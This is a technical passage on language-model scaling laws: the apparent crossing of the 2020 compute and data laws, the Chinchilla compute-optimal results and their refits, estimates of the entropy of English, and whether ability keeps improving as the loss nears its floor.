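The estimated floor also depends on context length. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that the loss on many English texts keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. The 2020 models' windows held only about 4,400 characters, so even a perfect fit to their losses would have given a floor above the entropy rate.

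The data law is the strongest evidence against exhaustion. It has no floor, and the loss it predicts is still falling at the crossing, from about 1.67 nats per token there to about 1.34 with ten times the text. If the law holds that far, a model at the crossing is limited by the amount of text it has, and more text of the same kind would still lower its loss.

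## The view that data takes over from compute as the limit

The data law still predicts a falling loss at the crossing, which suggests that the loss will keep falling, but only as fast as the supply of text allows. The exhaustion view instead predicts that the loss will level off near the crossing because models will have nothing more to learn from text. Henighan and colleagues proposed the data limit in October 2020 as a "plausible hypothesis" and said that they did not know for certain what resolves the contradiction.

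### How the compute curve would bend

Their hypothesis came from the graph in which larger image networks had learning curves closer to the data law. A learning curve shows the loss after one pass through the data, while the data law allows repeated passes, so the gap between them is roughly what the network failed to learn the first time. If the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, were perfect, a large enough network would learn all it could in one pass, and a second would not lower the loss further.

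The 2020 fits for text also imply that the gap shrinks with compute. A compute-efficient run ends 25% above the data law at 1 PF-day and 12% above it at 100 PF-days. Henighan and colleagues suggested that the gap closes near the crossing, where the compute curve would bend to follow the data law instead of passing below it. On this account, the compute law is steep because optimization is inefficient in small networks. A larger network gains from both its extra capacity and its better use of each token, and the second gain ends when the gap closes.

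The team drew the same graph for text, using the learning curves of the GPT-3 models, and found the same pattern. They could only estimate the data law for text from the earlier experiments, so they shaded a 2% band around it. Neither graph includes a run past the crossing, so both show an approach to the data law but no bend. The team wrote that the hypothesis would be interesting to investigate in the future.

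They also expected the best ratio of text to model size to change after the bend, perhaps to the ratio needed to avoid overfitting. By a rough calculation, if a laboratory keeps to the old rule and puts most new compute into the network, the loss follows the data line. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 6%, compared with 11% before the bend. If text instead grows as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters, and the network reads everything once, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 9 to 10%, depending on which 2020 data fit one uses. In that case, because compute C is proportional to N times the number of tokens, N grows as C^0.57 and the text as C^0.43.

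Rebalancing would therefore recover most of the lost progress, but using ten times the compute would then require 2.7 times as much text instead of 1.9 times.

### Nostalgebraist's account

Nostalgebraist, who had already written about the contradiction in the first paper, explained the new hypothesis at much greater length than OpenAI had. He started from the limit that a training run can't learn from more distinct tokens than it processes, which makes the two laws comparable. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens, of which about 238 billion were distinct.

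He then asked why the compute-efficient plan adds text so slowly. The plan relies on stopping while the loss is still about 10% above the network's final level. That figure comes from the 2020 formula for learning curves,

L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

where S is the number of parameter updates, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss the network would eventually reach, and the second is what further training would remove. Making the network 1% larger and the training 1% shorter costs the same compute. The first term then falls by 0.077% and the second rises by 0.76%. At the best split the two changes cancel, so the second term must be 0.077/0.76, or about a tenth, of the first.

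Nostalgebraist argued that this reasoning fails once a network learns nearly everything it can from a token after seeing it once. He compared the network to a mining machine and the dataset to a quarry. Upgrading a wasteful machine is a cheap way to get more out of the quarry, but once the machine extracts nearly everything the quarry holds, getting much more requires a bigger quarry.

The 10% rule can't show when data would take over from compute as the limit, because the formula behind it describes training on unlimited text. The argument for a switch concerns how much a network can learn from the text it has. Both that argument and estimates of when the switch would come rest on the data law.

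Nostalgebraist thought that data had nearly become the limit already. He read the graph for text as showing that the GPT-2 models and the smaller GPT-3 models were still far from the data law, but that the learning curve of the full GPT-3 looked much like it. The published fits only partly support this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so its training took about 3,600 PF-days, and the compute law based on the GPT-3 runs gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token for that budget. For 238 billion distinct tokens, the data law gives 1.67, which is 4% lower. The joint fit of model size and data, from the same 2020 paper, gives 1.56, which is 10% lower. GPT-3 was therefore close to the limit under the data law but still some way off under the joint fit, and the shaded band of 2% doesn't cover the difference.

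### How far scaling could go

Nostalgebraist did not think that data becoming the limit would refute the idea that scale improves models. He expected laboratories to spend less of each increase in compute on larger networks and more on text. But he was pessimistic about the supply of text. The web collection Common Crawl, as used for GPT-3, held 410 billion tokens, which he considered close to all the text there was for practical purposes. By the data law, going from 238 billion tokens to 410 billion lowers the minimum loss by about 5%. He concluded that scaling on text alone would not stay productive much past GPT-3, and that a noticeably smarter GPT-4 would have to learn from other material, such as images. He returned to the limits of data in 2022, after new experiments on how to divide compute.

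The estimate of supply was too low. Cagnetta and colleagues describe the datasets of current leading models as well over a trillion tokens. This error does not count against a switch from compute to data as the limit, since the hypothesis predicts that a laboratory short of text will look for more.

Readers who replied to nostalgebraist disagreed mainly about how to get more out of the available text. One proposed running a small model over Common Crawl and discarding the text it predicted easily, so that a larger model would learn more from each remaining token. Nostalgebraist answered that this helps only if there is more text than there is time to train on, and he expected this to stop being true soon for text, though perhaps not for video. Another reader pointed out that the hardest passages to predict are often random noise, so filtering for difficulty would keep the wrong text.

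They also disagreed about the value of specialised collections. Nostalgebraist doubted that large amounts of code would help a model outside programming, and said that a general web crawl covers many subjects without anyone having to choose them. The reader who had proposed the filter replied that the code-sharing site GitHub also holds discussions, bug reports, political organising and banned books, and that models transfer what they learn from one kind of text to another. This matters for the data law, which counts all tokens equally.

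The same reader described a network that learns everything from its text as approaching the entropy, with little left to learn after that. A third reader objected that this confuses the entropy with the limit set by a finite amount of text. Even an ideal learner's loss stays above the entropy when it has seen only finite text, because more text would teach it more. The data law describes this finite-text limit. If the compute curve bends onto the data law, the loss at the bend reflects what networks can learn from that much text, and it gives only an upper bound on the entropy.

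### How sharp the switch would be

In a separate discussion of what the size of the human brain implies for artificial networks, nostalgebraist plotted the joint formula with model size on one axis and data on the other. Lines of equal loss are nearly L-shaped, and far from the corner only the scarcer resource matters. With the 2020 constants, going from a trillion to a quadrillion parameters lowers the loss by less than 10% if the text stays at a trillion tokens, and by more than 40% if the text also grows a thousandfold. The second figure doesn't account for the entropy of English, so it is an extrapolation of the formula, not a forecast.

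His correspondent noticed that the corners seemed to lie where the number of tokens equals the number of parameters. He inferred that a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, perhaps 10¹⁵, would be wasteful without 10¹⁵ data points. Nostalgebraist replied that the match was a coincidence resulting from the choice of units. If a data point were a window of about 1,000 tokens, the same plot would put the corner at 10¹² data points. The scaling laws describe how the loss changes with scale, but they don't establish what ratio of data to size suits a different kind of learner.

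The match is also inexact in tokens. Setting the two terms of the joint formula equal gives about 4 tokens per parameter for a model with a billion parameters, somewhat less than 1 for a trillion, and about 0.1 for 10¹⁵.

### Predicting the data law from language

One reply to nostalgebraist raised the question of how much of the data law's slope comes from the structure of the text, which the 2020 papers had left open. The rate of progress after the bend is largely fixed if the slope is a property of language, but better engineering could change it if the slope reflects the network or the training method.

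In a theory published in February 2026, Cagnetta and colleagues derive the slope from two measurements on text. The first is how strongly tokens a given distance apart are linked. For each distance n, they calculate how much more often every pair of tokens occurs n places apart than chance would produce, and take the strongest pattern in the resulting table. Its strength falls roughly as n^−β. With D tokens of training text, random fluctuations in these counts are of order 1/√D, so a link is detectable only if n^−β is larger than that. The greatest useful distance, which they call the prediction time horizon, therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).

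The second measurement is how fast the entropy of the next token falls as the context gets longer. Above the entropy rate, it falls as n^−γ. Replacing n with the horizon gives

loss − entropy rate ∝ D^(−γ/2β)

The researchers measured both exponents on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ (entropy) | β (links between tokens) | Predicted data exponent |
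|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text makes the horizon 3.7 times longer and reduces the loss above the entropy rate by about 35%. No part of this prediction was fitted to the learning curves.

The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the tokens within its horizon, so the length of the horizon limits its performance. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on contexts of up to 12 tokens in a GPT-2-style model. As the amount of text D grew, the remaining error on those short contexts fell faster than D^−0.185, as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that only count short sequences of tokens.

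With GPT-2-style models, the measured slope matched the prediction over up to 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve and all 8 WikiText points. Losses for different context lengths also nearly fell onto one curve when rescaled by the two exponents. But the curves for a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories lined up better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7 than with the measured 0.88, although the model's overall slope still matched the prediction.

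The rescaling multiplies each loss by n^γ without first subtracting the entropy rate, so it works well only while that rate is small compared with the losses. The experiments therefore support the theory's account of the slope better than its account of the value the loss approaches.

Both exponents are higher than the 0.095 of the 2020 data law for web pages, which suggests that the slope varies with the kind of text. If text grows as C^0.27, a data exponent of 0.050/0.27, or 0.185, would make the data line parallel to the 2020 compute line, so the two would never cross. TinyStories has that exponent, though a compute law fitted to children's stories would presumably have a different slope too.

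These experiments were far from the crossing. The longest horizon they reached was a few tens of tokens, while current models have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. In WikiText, the links between tokens also weaken in two stages as distance grows, and the researchers used the rate for the first stage, which ends at about 32 tokens. A larger dataset would push the horizon into the second stage, where the predicted exponent could change, along with the straight line on which the crossing depends.

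### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

A power law in the loss can arise without any in the data, although the theory traces it to power laws in language. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found this with random walks on graphs in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by stepping from point to point. Each point serves as a token, and each step goes to one of about 13 neighbours with equal probability. Even the best predictor, which knows every point's neighbours, has a loss of about 2.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 13.

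Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the steps follow a power law. Yet the loss of small two-layer transformers fell towards a constant as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. An exponential curve fitted to this decline had a squared error 24 times as large as the power law's. A program that counted the steps would have an exponent of 1, so the transformers used the data less efficiently than counting.

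Barkeshli and colleagues then made the sequences gradually more like English. They started with sequences from a model that picks each token based only on the previous one, using pair frequencies from real web text, then moved to text generated by small transformers, and finally to the web text itself. The table gives their results for two-layer transformers with a context of 50 tokens.

| Training sequences | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
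|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from pairs of tokens | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for model size halves between the first row and the last, while the exponent for data changes much less. The figure of 3.18 nats for real text is far too high to be the entropy of English and mostly reflects the small networks and short context.

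These data exponents are several times the 0.095 of the 2020 law, partly because Barkeshli and colleagues include a constant in every fit. They found that leaving out the constant can easily cut an exponent by more than half. They also train networks of a fixed size for one pass over the data, so their exponents measure how fast a particular network approaches its own limit, which may be far above the entropy of the text.

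The two 2026 studies disagree less than they appear to. In a random walk, the next token depends only on the current one, so a longer horizon does not help, and all the error comes from imperfect estimates of the step probabilities. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this kind of error disappears quickly in language, and the random-walk exponents, which are well above 0.185, are consistent with that. With enough text, most of the loss would then come from the limited horizon, whose effect shrinks more slowly. On this reading, networks can produce power laws from almost any sequence, but the slow decline of the loss on English comes from links between distant words.

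Optimization may still affect the slope. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks reach a given loss in fewer updates because training finds good solutions more easily in them, which is close to the mechanism behind the proposed bend. They add that small networks could often represent a better solution than the one training finds. If each network size had its own ideal training method, the power law in model size might disappear. The compute law would then partly describe the training methods of 2020, and better methods could make the bend come earlier by helping smaller networks learn more from a single pass over the data.

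## The view that the crossing came from giving models too little data

Both readings of the crossing so far rely on the rule that a compute-efficient run needs only slightly more text as compute grows. In the 2020 fits, text grows as C^0.27, where C is the training compute, and the lines meet because this growth is so slow. In March 2022 a team at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, reported that text should grow about as C^0.5. If so, the crossing came from training models on too little text and is little evidence about language itself.

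### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to find the best split of compute between network size and training text. First, they trained each size of network for four different lengths and found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the network size with the lowest loss within each. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses. All three methods showed that network size and training text should grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases, and the usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter.

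The team tested this against the 2020 rule at a budget of 10²¹ operations, about 12 PF-days. At that budget, the 2020 fits give an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the new fits give 2.86 billion. The team trained two networks of roughly those sizes, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

They then trained Chinchilla, the model the study is usually named after, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and had a lower loss on all 19 test collections for which the team reported results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting compute differently between parameters and tokens, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, which lowers the loss by itself. The team also warned that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of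 the test text.

### Why the 2020 exponent came out too high

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training usually lowers it towards zero, which noticeably improves the loss near the end. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it over 131 billion tokens for every network and used the losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. After 13 billion tokens, the learning rate was still about 98% of its peak, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there.

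The penalty was heaviest for short runs, which matter most at small budgets. The comparison there favoured small networks that trained for longer, so the apparent best size started too low and then grew too fast as budgets increased. In the 2022 tests, a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly worsened the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues listed among the 2020 paper's caveats that a short run might tolerate a higher learning rate and that they hadn't tried one. They had compared learning rate schedules and judged the choice "mostly irrelevant", but they tested this on a network of 3 million parameters. They also said the finding was about results at convergence, and compute-efficient runs stop well before that.

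The learning-rate explanation remains common. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, attributes the 2020 result to extrapolation from the early part of training. But Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, obtained nearly the same exponent without any learning-rate effect. They assumed the 2022 formula was correct and used it to generate losses for 20 imaginary networks, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. They counted parameters as the 2020 team had, leaving out the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The best size then grew with an exponent close to 0.73.

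A rough calculation suggests why. With the 2020 vocabulary, a network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters outside the tables and 6.4 million inside them. A network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 1.5 billion outside and 80 million inside. Between these two networks, the total grows about 230-fold, but the count without the tables grows 3,750-fold. An exponent of 0.50 for the total therefore becomes about 0.76 for the count without the tables. On this account, 0.73 described small networks fairly well, and the mistake was to extend it to a trillion parameters, where the tables hardly matter.

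Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 pattern with real training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They copied the batch size and the 131-billion-token schedule, and left the output layer out of the parameter count. The schedule began with a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rises from zero, so a run that stopped at 3 billion tokens would have spent about half its length warming up. Their fit for model size came close to C^0.88, the 2020 result before the correction for batch size. They matched all these settings at once, so the reproduction alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

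### Recomputing the crossing

Suppose a laboratory follows the 20-to-1 rule and every other 2020 constant stays the same. (The figures in this part are calculations, not published results.) At six operations per parameter per token, a budget of C PF-days then pays for 8.5 × 10⁸ × C^0.5 parameters and 1.7 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.5 tokens. With that much text, the 2020 data law gives a minimum loss of 2.152 nats per token at 1 PF-day, falling as C^−0.0475. The compute law gives 2.658 and falls as C^−0.050. The lines meet when

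ln C = ln(2.658 / 2.152) / (0.050 − 0.0475) = 0.211 / 0.0025 ≈ 85

which is about 10³⁷ PF-days. The compute law's loss there is 0.04 nats per token, which would mean typically giving the right token a probability of 96%. Entropy would stop the compute law long before that.

The number 10³⁷ is fragile, because the two lines are now almost exactly parallel. Doubling the text, as the 2020 derivation did to allow for batch size, moves the meeting point to about 10⁴⁸. Whether the lines meet at all depends on which of the 2022 methods supplies the growth rates:

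| Source of the split | Size grows as | Text grows as | Minimum loss from the data law falls as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 fits | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | C^−0.026 |
| 2022, best run at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | C^−0.0475 |
| 2022, nine fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | C^−0.0485 |
| 2022, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | C^−0.0513 |

In the last row, the minimum loss starts below the compute law and falls faster, so the lines never meet at larger budgets. The same happens with equal growth if the data law is replaced by the 2020 joint fit, whose data exponent is 0.103.

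However, by the 2020 law for model size, a network that follows the 20-to-1 rule is too small. Its lowest possible loss falls only as C^−0.038, and the compute law drops below it near 4,000 PF-days, at 54 billion parameters and 1.75 nats. The limit now comes from too few parameters instead of too little text, and it is reached with less compute than the original crossing. The 2020 laws and the 2022 split therefore can't both be right, and the recomputation is not a forecast that the compute law will hold to 10³⁷ PF-days. It does show that the published crossing depended on slow growth in the amount of text.

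The 2020 loss laws probably have the same bias as the 2020 split. In March 2022 nostalgebraist pointed this out for the data law. The runs behind it ended when the test loss stopped falling, which happened sooner with less text. The fixed schedule would therefore have hurt the runs on small datasets most, making the loss appear to fall faster with data than it does. If the true data exponent is 10% lower and the law still matches the loss at 23 billion tokens, the recomputed crossing drops from 10³⁷ to about 10¹³ PF-days. The compute law may also be too steep, since short runs mattered most at its lower end. Correcting that would raise the crossing again, so its position can't be settled by adjusting one law at a time.

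### The 2022 formula

The third method used by Hoffmann and colleagues avoids the contradiction by putting size and text into a single formula with a constant:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, each seen once. The first term is the irreducible loss, the second is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. No combination of size and text can take the predicted loss below 1.69 nats, so the formula needs no separate compute law that could conflict with a data law.

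By this formula, a model at the published crossing, with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, is trained on too little text. The size term is 0.034 and the data term 0.179, so the loss is 1.90 nats, about 0.2 above its floor. The data term makes up 84% of that gap. Ten times more text would lower the loss by 0.085 nats, while a network ten times larger would lower it by only 0.018.

The 2020 joint fit gives 1.46 nats for the same model size and amount of text. The two figures come from different tokenizers and collections of text, so the 0.44-nat gap is only a rough measure of how far the formulas disagree. Much of the gap comes from the other formula's constant, since the 2020 formula would let the loss fall towards zero.

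### Two numbers close to 1.7

The constant of 1.69 nearly equals the 1.7 nats at the 2020 crossing. Someone who believed the crossing measured the entropy of text could take this as confirmation from a different laboratory and method.

The match is weak evidence because the two studies used different tokenizers and different text. DeepMind's vocabulary had only about 32,000 entries, so its tokens were probably shorter than OpenAI's. For example, if DeepMind's tokens averaged 4.0 characters instead of 4.3, 1.69 nats per token would be 0.61 bits per character, compared with 0.57 for the 2020 crossing. DeepMind's text also included books, news, computer code and Wikipedia, not just web pages. Chinchilla's loss ranged from 0.34 bits per byte on code to 1.11 on mathematics problems, so a different mixture would have a different floor.

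Both numbers are also uncertain. Other combinations of the 2020 constants put the loss at the crossing as low as 1.26 nats. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the DeepMind team had fitted the 2022 constant badly. The researchers, at the institute Epoch AI, recovered the results of 240 runs from the colours of the points on a published graph, which gives each loss to within about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to these results gave a constant of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and the original value is about four standard errors lower. Including five runs with very little text per parameter, which they had excluded as outliers, raised the constant to 1.89, with a standard error of 0.044.

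The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the program stop before it found the best values. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the team's other two methods. The refit gives about 20.

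The refit changes the constant far more than it changes the predicted losses. At 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, its predicted loss is 1.93 nats, 0.03 above the original prediction, but its constant differs from the original by 0.12. The constant is the loss with unlimited model size and training text, so it depends on extrapolation more than any other part of the formula.

### Whether the constant is the entropy

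Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the constant "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". They split the loss into the loss of an ideal predictor, the extra loss of the best network with N parameters, and the extra loss from training that network on a finite sample in one pass. If the last two shrink to zero, only the entropy remains. They assumed, as Henighan and colleagues did in their estimates for images, that an unlimited transformer would match the ideal predictor.

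The argument also doesn't determine the shape of the two extra terms. The team noted that theory suggests exponents of about one half for model size in simple two-layer networks, and no more than one half for data. Their fits gave 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. The constant is the loss that the two fitted power laws don't account for, so terms of a different shape would give a different constant.

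Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, showed that the formula's constant is sensitive to how parameters are counted. They shifted every network's parameter count by the same amount, which could happen by including or excluding the embedding tables, and refitted the formula. As the shift went from about 40 million fewer parameters to 40 million more, the constant rose from 1.565 to 1.897, although the losses and the text were unchanged. They called this rise gentle, which was reasonable because they were testing whether the advice to laboratories survives errors in the counts, but a spread of 21% is large for an estimate of entropy.

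They found that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter whether one uses the published sizes of the DeepMind networks or the sizes that a standard formula gives for the same designs, which differ by up to 15.2%. However, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets above 10²⁶ operations, about a million PF-days.

A newer formula gives another reason to distrust the constant. In the 2022 formula the effects of network size and amount of text add up, whereas the 2020 joint fit lets each affect the other. *Skaling* (2026) combines that interaction with exponents like those of the 2022 formula. On one large set of training runs, the 2022 formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one 99.8%, but the new formula's error was about a third as large when predicting larger networks. For the most distant extrapolation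 this advantage nearly vanished, with errors of 2.32 and 2.46. When the fit used an L-shaped selection of the same runs, however, the 2022 formula had an error of 9.82 at that distance and the new one 1.57. Formulas that fit the measured losses about equally well can therefore extrapolate differently, and estimating the entropy requires the most extreme extrapolation.

Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, concluded more carefully from the original fit that the formula can hold at unlimited model size and training text only if the entropy of English is below 1.69 nats per token. The constant is therefore at most an upper limit on that entropy, and even this depends on the formula staying accurate far beyond the training runs it was fitted to.

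### The bend in the 2022 curve

An appendix to the DeepMind paper plots the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. On logarithmic axes the points don't quite form a straight line. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last third of the points and found that the slope changed, so small networks give different projections from larger ones. They left the curvature out of their analysis, but noted that it might make even smaller networks optimal at large amounts of compute.

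Nostalgebraist suspected that this was the old inconsistency showing up in measurements, and that the curve was starting to bend from the compute law onto the data law, as OpenAI had suggested in late 2020. He added that this doesn't conflict with the advice to use more text, which concerns the relative value of model size and text at a given budget.

A constant in the loss would also produce a bend. When compute C is split optimally between model size and text, the reducible loss in the 2022 formula falls as C^−0.154, so the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is −0.154 × (1 − 1.69 / L). The slope is −0.050 at a loss of 2.5 nats, the same as in the 2020 compute law, and −0.024 at 2.0 nats. Neither size nor text becomes the main limit in this formula, because the optimal split keeps the data term about 1.2 times as large as the size term at every budget. This balance follows from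 the form of the formula, so the formula can't rule out a switch from one limit to the other. But slight curvature in networks of at most 16 billion parameters fits both explanations, and nostalgebraist presented his explanation only as a suspicion.

### Text as the scarce input

Later in 2022, nostalgebraist argued in a longer post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, that data, rather than model size, had become the scarce input. The 2022 formula supports this. For Gopher, its size term is 0.05 nats and its data term is 0.25. An infinitely large Gopher trained on the same 300 billion tokens would therefore lower its loss by only 0.05 nats, while the original network trained on unlimited text would lower it by 0.25.

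For a network of a trillion parameters, the three DeepMind methods give compute-optimal training sets of about 21, 27 and 94 trillion tokens, far more than the 10¹² tokens at the 2020 crossing. As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers often train a small network on far more text than that because small networks are cheaper to run.

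People who forecast AI progress disagreed about whether the correction should bring their predicted dates for powerful AI closer or push them back. Nardo thought it mostly brought them closer, because laboratories had been wasting compute and could improve at once by changing the split between model size and data. The gain was limited. By the 2022 formula, Chinchilla's loss is 0.06 nats below Gopher's, and a well-balanced run could match Gopher with roughly a quarter of its compute. Nardo also examined 45 language models published between 2018 and 2022 and found that training text had grown roughly as C^0.43, between the 2020 and 2022 rules, so part of the correction had already happened.

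One argument for later dates is that the 2022 formula predicts a higher loss than the 2020 one for most combinations of model size and amount of text, including very large ones. Nardo questioned that comparison because the 2020 formula sets no lower limit on loss and must fail at large scale. The supply of text is a more serious concern. Nardo calculated that if only 3.2 trillion tokens were available, developers following the new recipe would use them all by December 2023, while the earlier trend could have continued until May 2025. Once the text ran out, extra compute could only go into larger networks or repeated text.

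Nardo expected better algorithms to ease the data shortage, because people learn language from far less text than models do, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. Nardo compared this to learning that a friend has run the first half of a marathon in a good time with untied shoelaces, so the second half should go faster once they are tied. Commenters objected that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, but nobody knows how to make a network learn as much as a person from the same text, and research can stall for years. One added that finding a large inefficiency leaves one fewer to find. Another thought developers would get around the limit by training on model-generated text that some other process had checked.

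These arguments partly concern different periods. A laboratory can change the split between model size and data in its next training run, which lowers the loss once. The need for text grows with every later increase in compute.

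## The view that ability keeps growing as the loss nears its floor

By the 2022 formula, a model at the published crossing has a loss only 0.2 nats above the formula's floor. Some researchers doubt that ability simply follows the loss. They expect the last small reductions in loss to come from the rarest and most meaningful structure in the text, so a model could become much more capable while its loss hardly moved. This argument matters to a laboratory deciding whether to train a larger model once the curve flattens, but it doesn't explain why the compute law and the data law cross.

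### Image models past the bend

The main experimental evidence comes from images. Henighan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to predict web photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, one colour value at a time. They then fine-tuned these networks to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, at the same resolution. To do this, they replaced the final layer, which predicted colours, with a new single-layer classifier. Its input was the output of the layer below, averaged over all the pixels. They then trained the whole network on the labels. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the labels alone, starting from random weights.

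The earlier training on photographs helped large networks greatly but made almost no difference to small ones. Among the fine-tuned networks, both the classification loss and the error rate fell as a power of model size. This trend continued well beyond 10 million parameters, where the loss on predicting photographs was already bending towards its floor. Larger pre-trained networks also learned the labels faster, while the networks that started from random weights overfitted. The team concluded that the "last few bits" near the floor contain a great deal of meaningful information.

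That phrase is imprecise at this resolution. The table is calculated from the team's fit for these images, which is 2.20 + (63 / N)^0.13 nats per token, where N is the number of parameters. Each image has 3,072 tokens.

| Parameters | Loss (nats per token) | Loss above the floor (nats per token) | Loss above the floor (nats per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 2.58 | 0.38 | 1,180 |
| 10⁶ | 2.48 | 0.28 | 870 |
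| 10⁷ | 2.41 | 0.21 | 650 |
| 10⁸ | 2.36 | 0.16 | 480 |

Going from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the total loss by only 2%, but it lowers the reducible loss by 26%, the same as every earlier tenfold step. The networks past the bend were still hundreds of nats per image above the floor. The team estimates that getting within 1 nat per image of it would take about 10²⁶ PF-days, compared with 1,900 PF-days for images of 8 by 8 pixels. The simplest explanation is that classification improved along with the reducible loss, which kept falling. As in the thought experiment with random tokens, the total loss looked flat only because most of it was irreducible.

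Another result in the same paper suggests that only a tiny part of the loss can depend on meaning. The team trained networks on images with captions, and compared the loss on an image after its caption with the loss after a blank one. For networks with a billion parameters, captions lowered the loss by about 8 nats per image on average. The floor for these images was about 2 nats per token, or more than 6,000 nats per image. A network that ignored captions would therefore have a loss only about 0.13% higher. That difference would be hard to see on a graph of total loss, but the network couldn't generate an image to match a caption.

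Henighan and colleagues gave a second explanation for the classification result. Training on photographs may keep a large network from overfitting the labels. Larger networks would then do better because they could use their size without overfitting, and the last part of the photograph loss need not contain anything special. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because network size and photograph loss changed together. A cleaner test would fine-tune networks of the same size whose training on photographs had stopped at different losses.

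The team's experiments on mathematics problems did separate the effect of network size from the effect of loss. Networks of different sizes with the same training loss scored about equally on problems of each difficulty, including problems harder than any in training. Larger networks did better mainly because they reached a lower loss. However, each problem has one right answer, and the team measured the loss only on the answers, so a low loss is almost the same as ability here.

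### From images to text

If the loss on text has a floor, abilities that depend on the reducible loss can likewise keep improving after the total loss flattens. But the experiment is harder to repeat with text. Much of the unpredictability of a photograph is probably in fine variations of colour that have little to do with what it shows. In text, chance and meaning are harder to separate, since word choice may reflect the writer's habits, the facts or the logic of an argument. Henighan and colleagues also had no language model whose loss had begun to flatten. They cited GPT-3 as further evidence that scale improves performance on other tasks, but its loss was still on the straight part of the curve.

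They also checked whether only some of the photographs accounted for the improvement. Across 1,000 test images, the loss followed a power law plus a constant at every level of difficulty they plotted, from the easiest 1% to the hardest 1%. A quick inspection of text passages found the same pattern. So the late gains don't come only from a few unusual passages, although they could come from rare details within ordinary ones.

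### Important errors that cost little

The essayist Gwern made the case for text in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Gwern describes what a model learns as its loss per character falls. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, learning to spell to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together to just under 3. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. These figures are illustrative, and Gwern based them on watching small networks that predict one character at a time.

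After that, the remaining errors are rare and each adds little to the average loss. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". If a model doesn't understand pronouns and guesses between "he" and "she", its loss on the sentence rises by one bit. The sentence has 73 characters, so the average loss rises by only 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Gwern estimates that calling a person alive and then, ten sentences later, dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

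If the compute law still held at the crossing, ten times the compute would lower the loss there by about 0.06 bits per character. That is more than four times the reduction from predicting pronouns perfectly, even if every sentence were like Janelle's. A reduction that looks small on a graph could therefore reflect gains in many abilities.

Gwern estimated that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and that models were more than 0.4 bits worse. Since a model learns the easy patterns first, this gap should come mostly from errors in logic, cause and effect, and common sense. Gwern asked how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it predicted every text as well as a person could.

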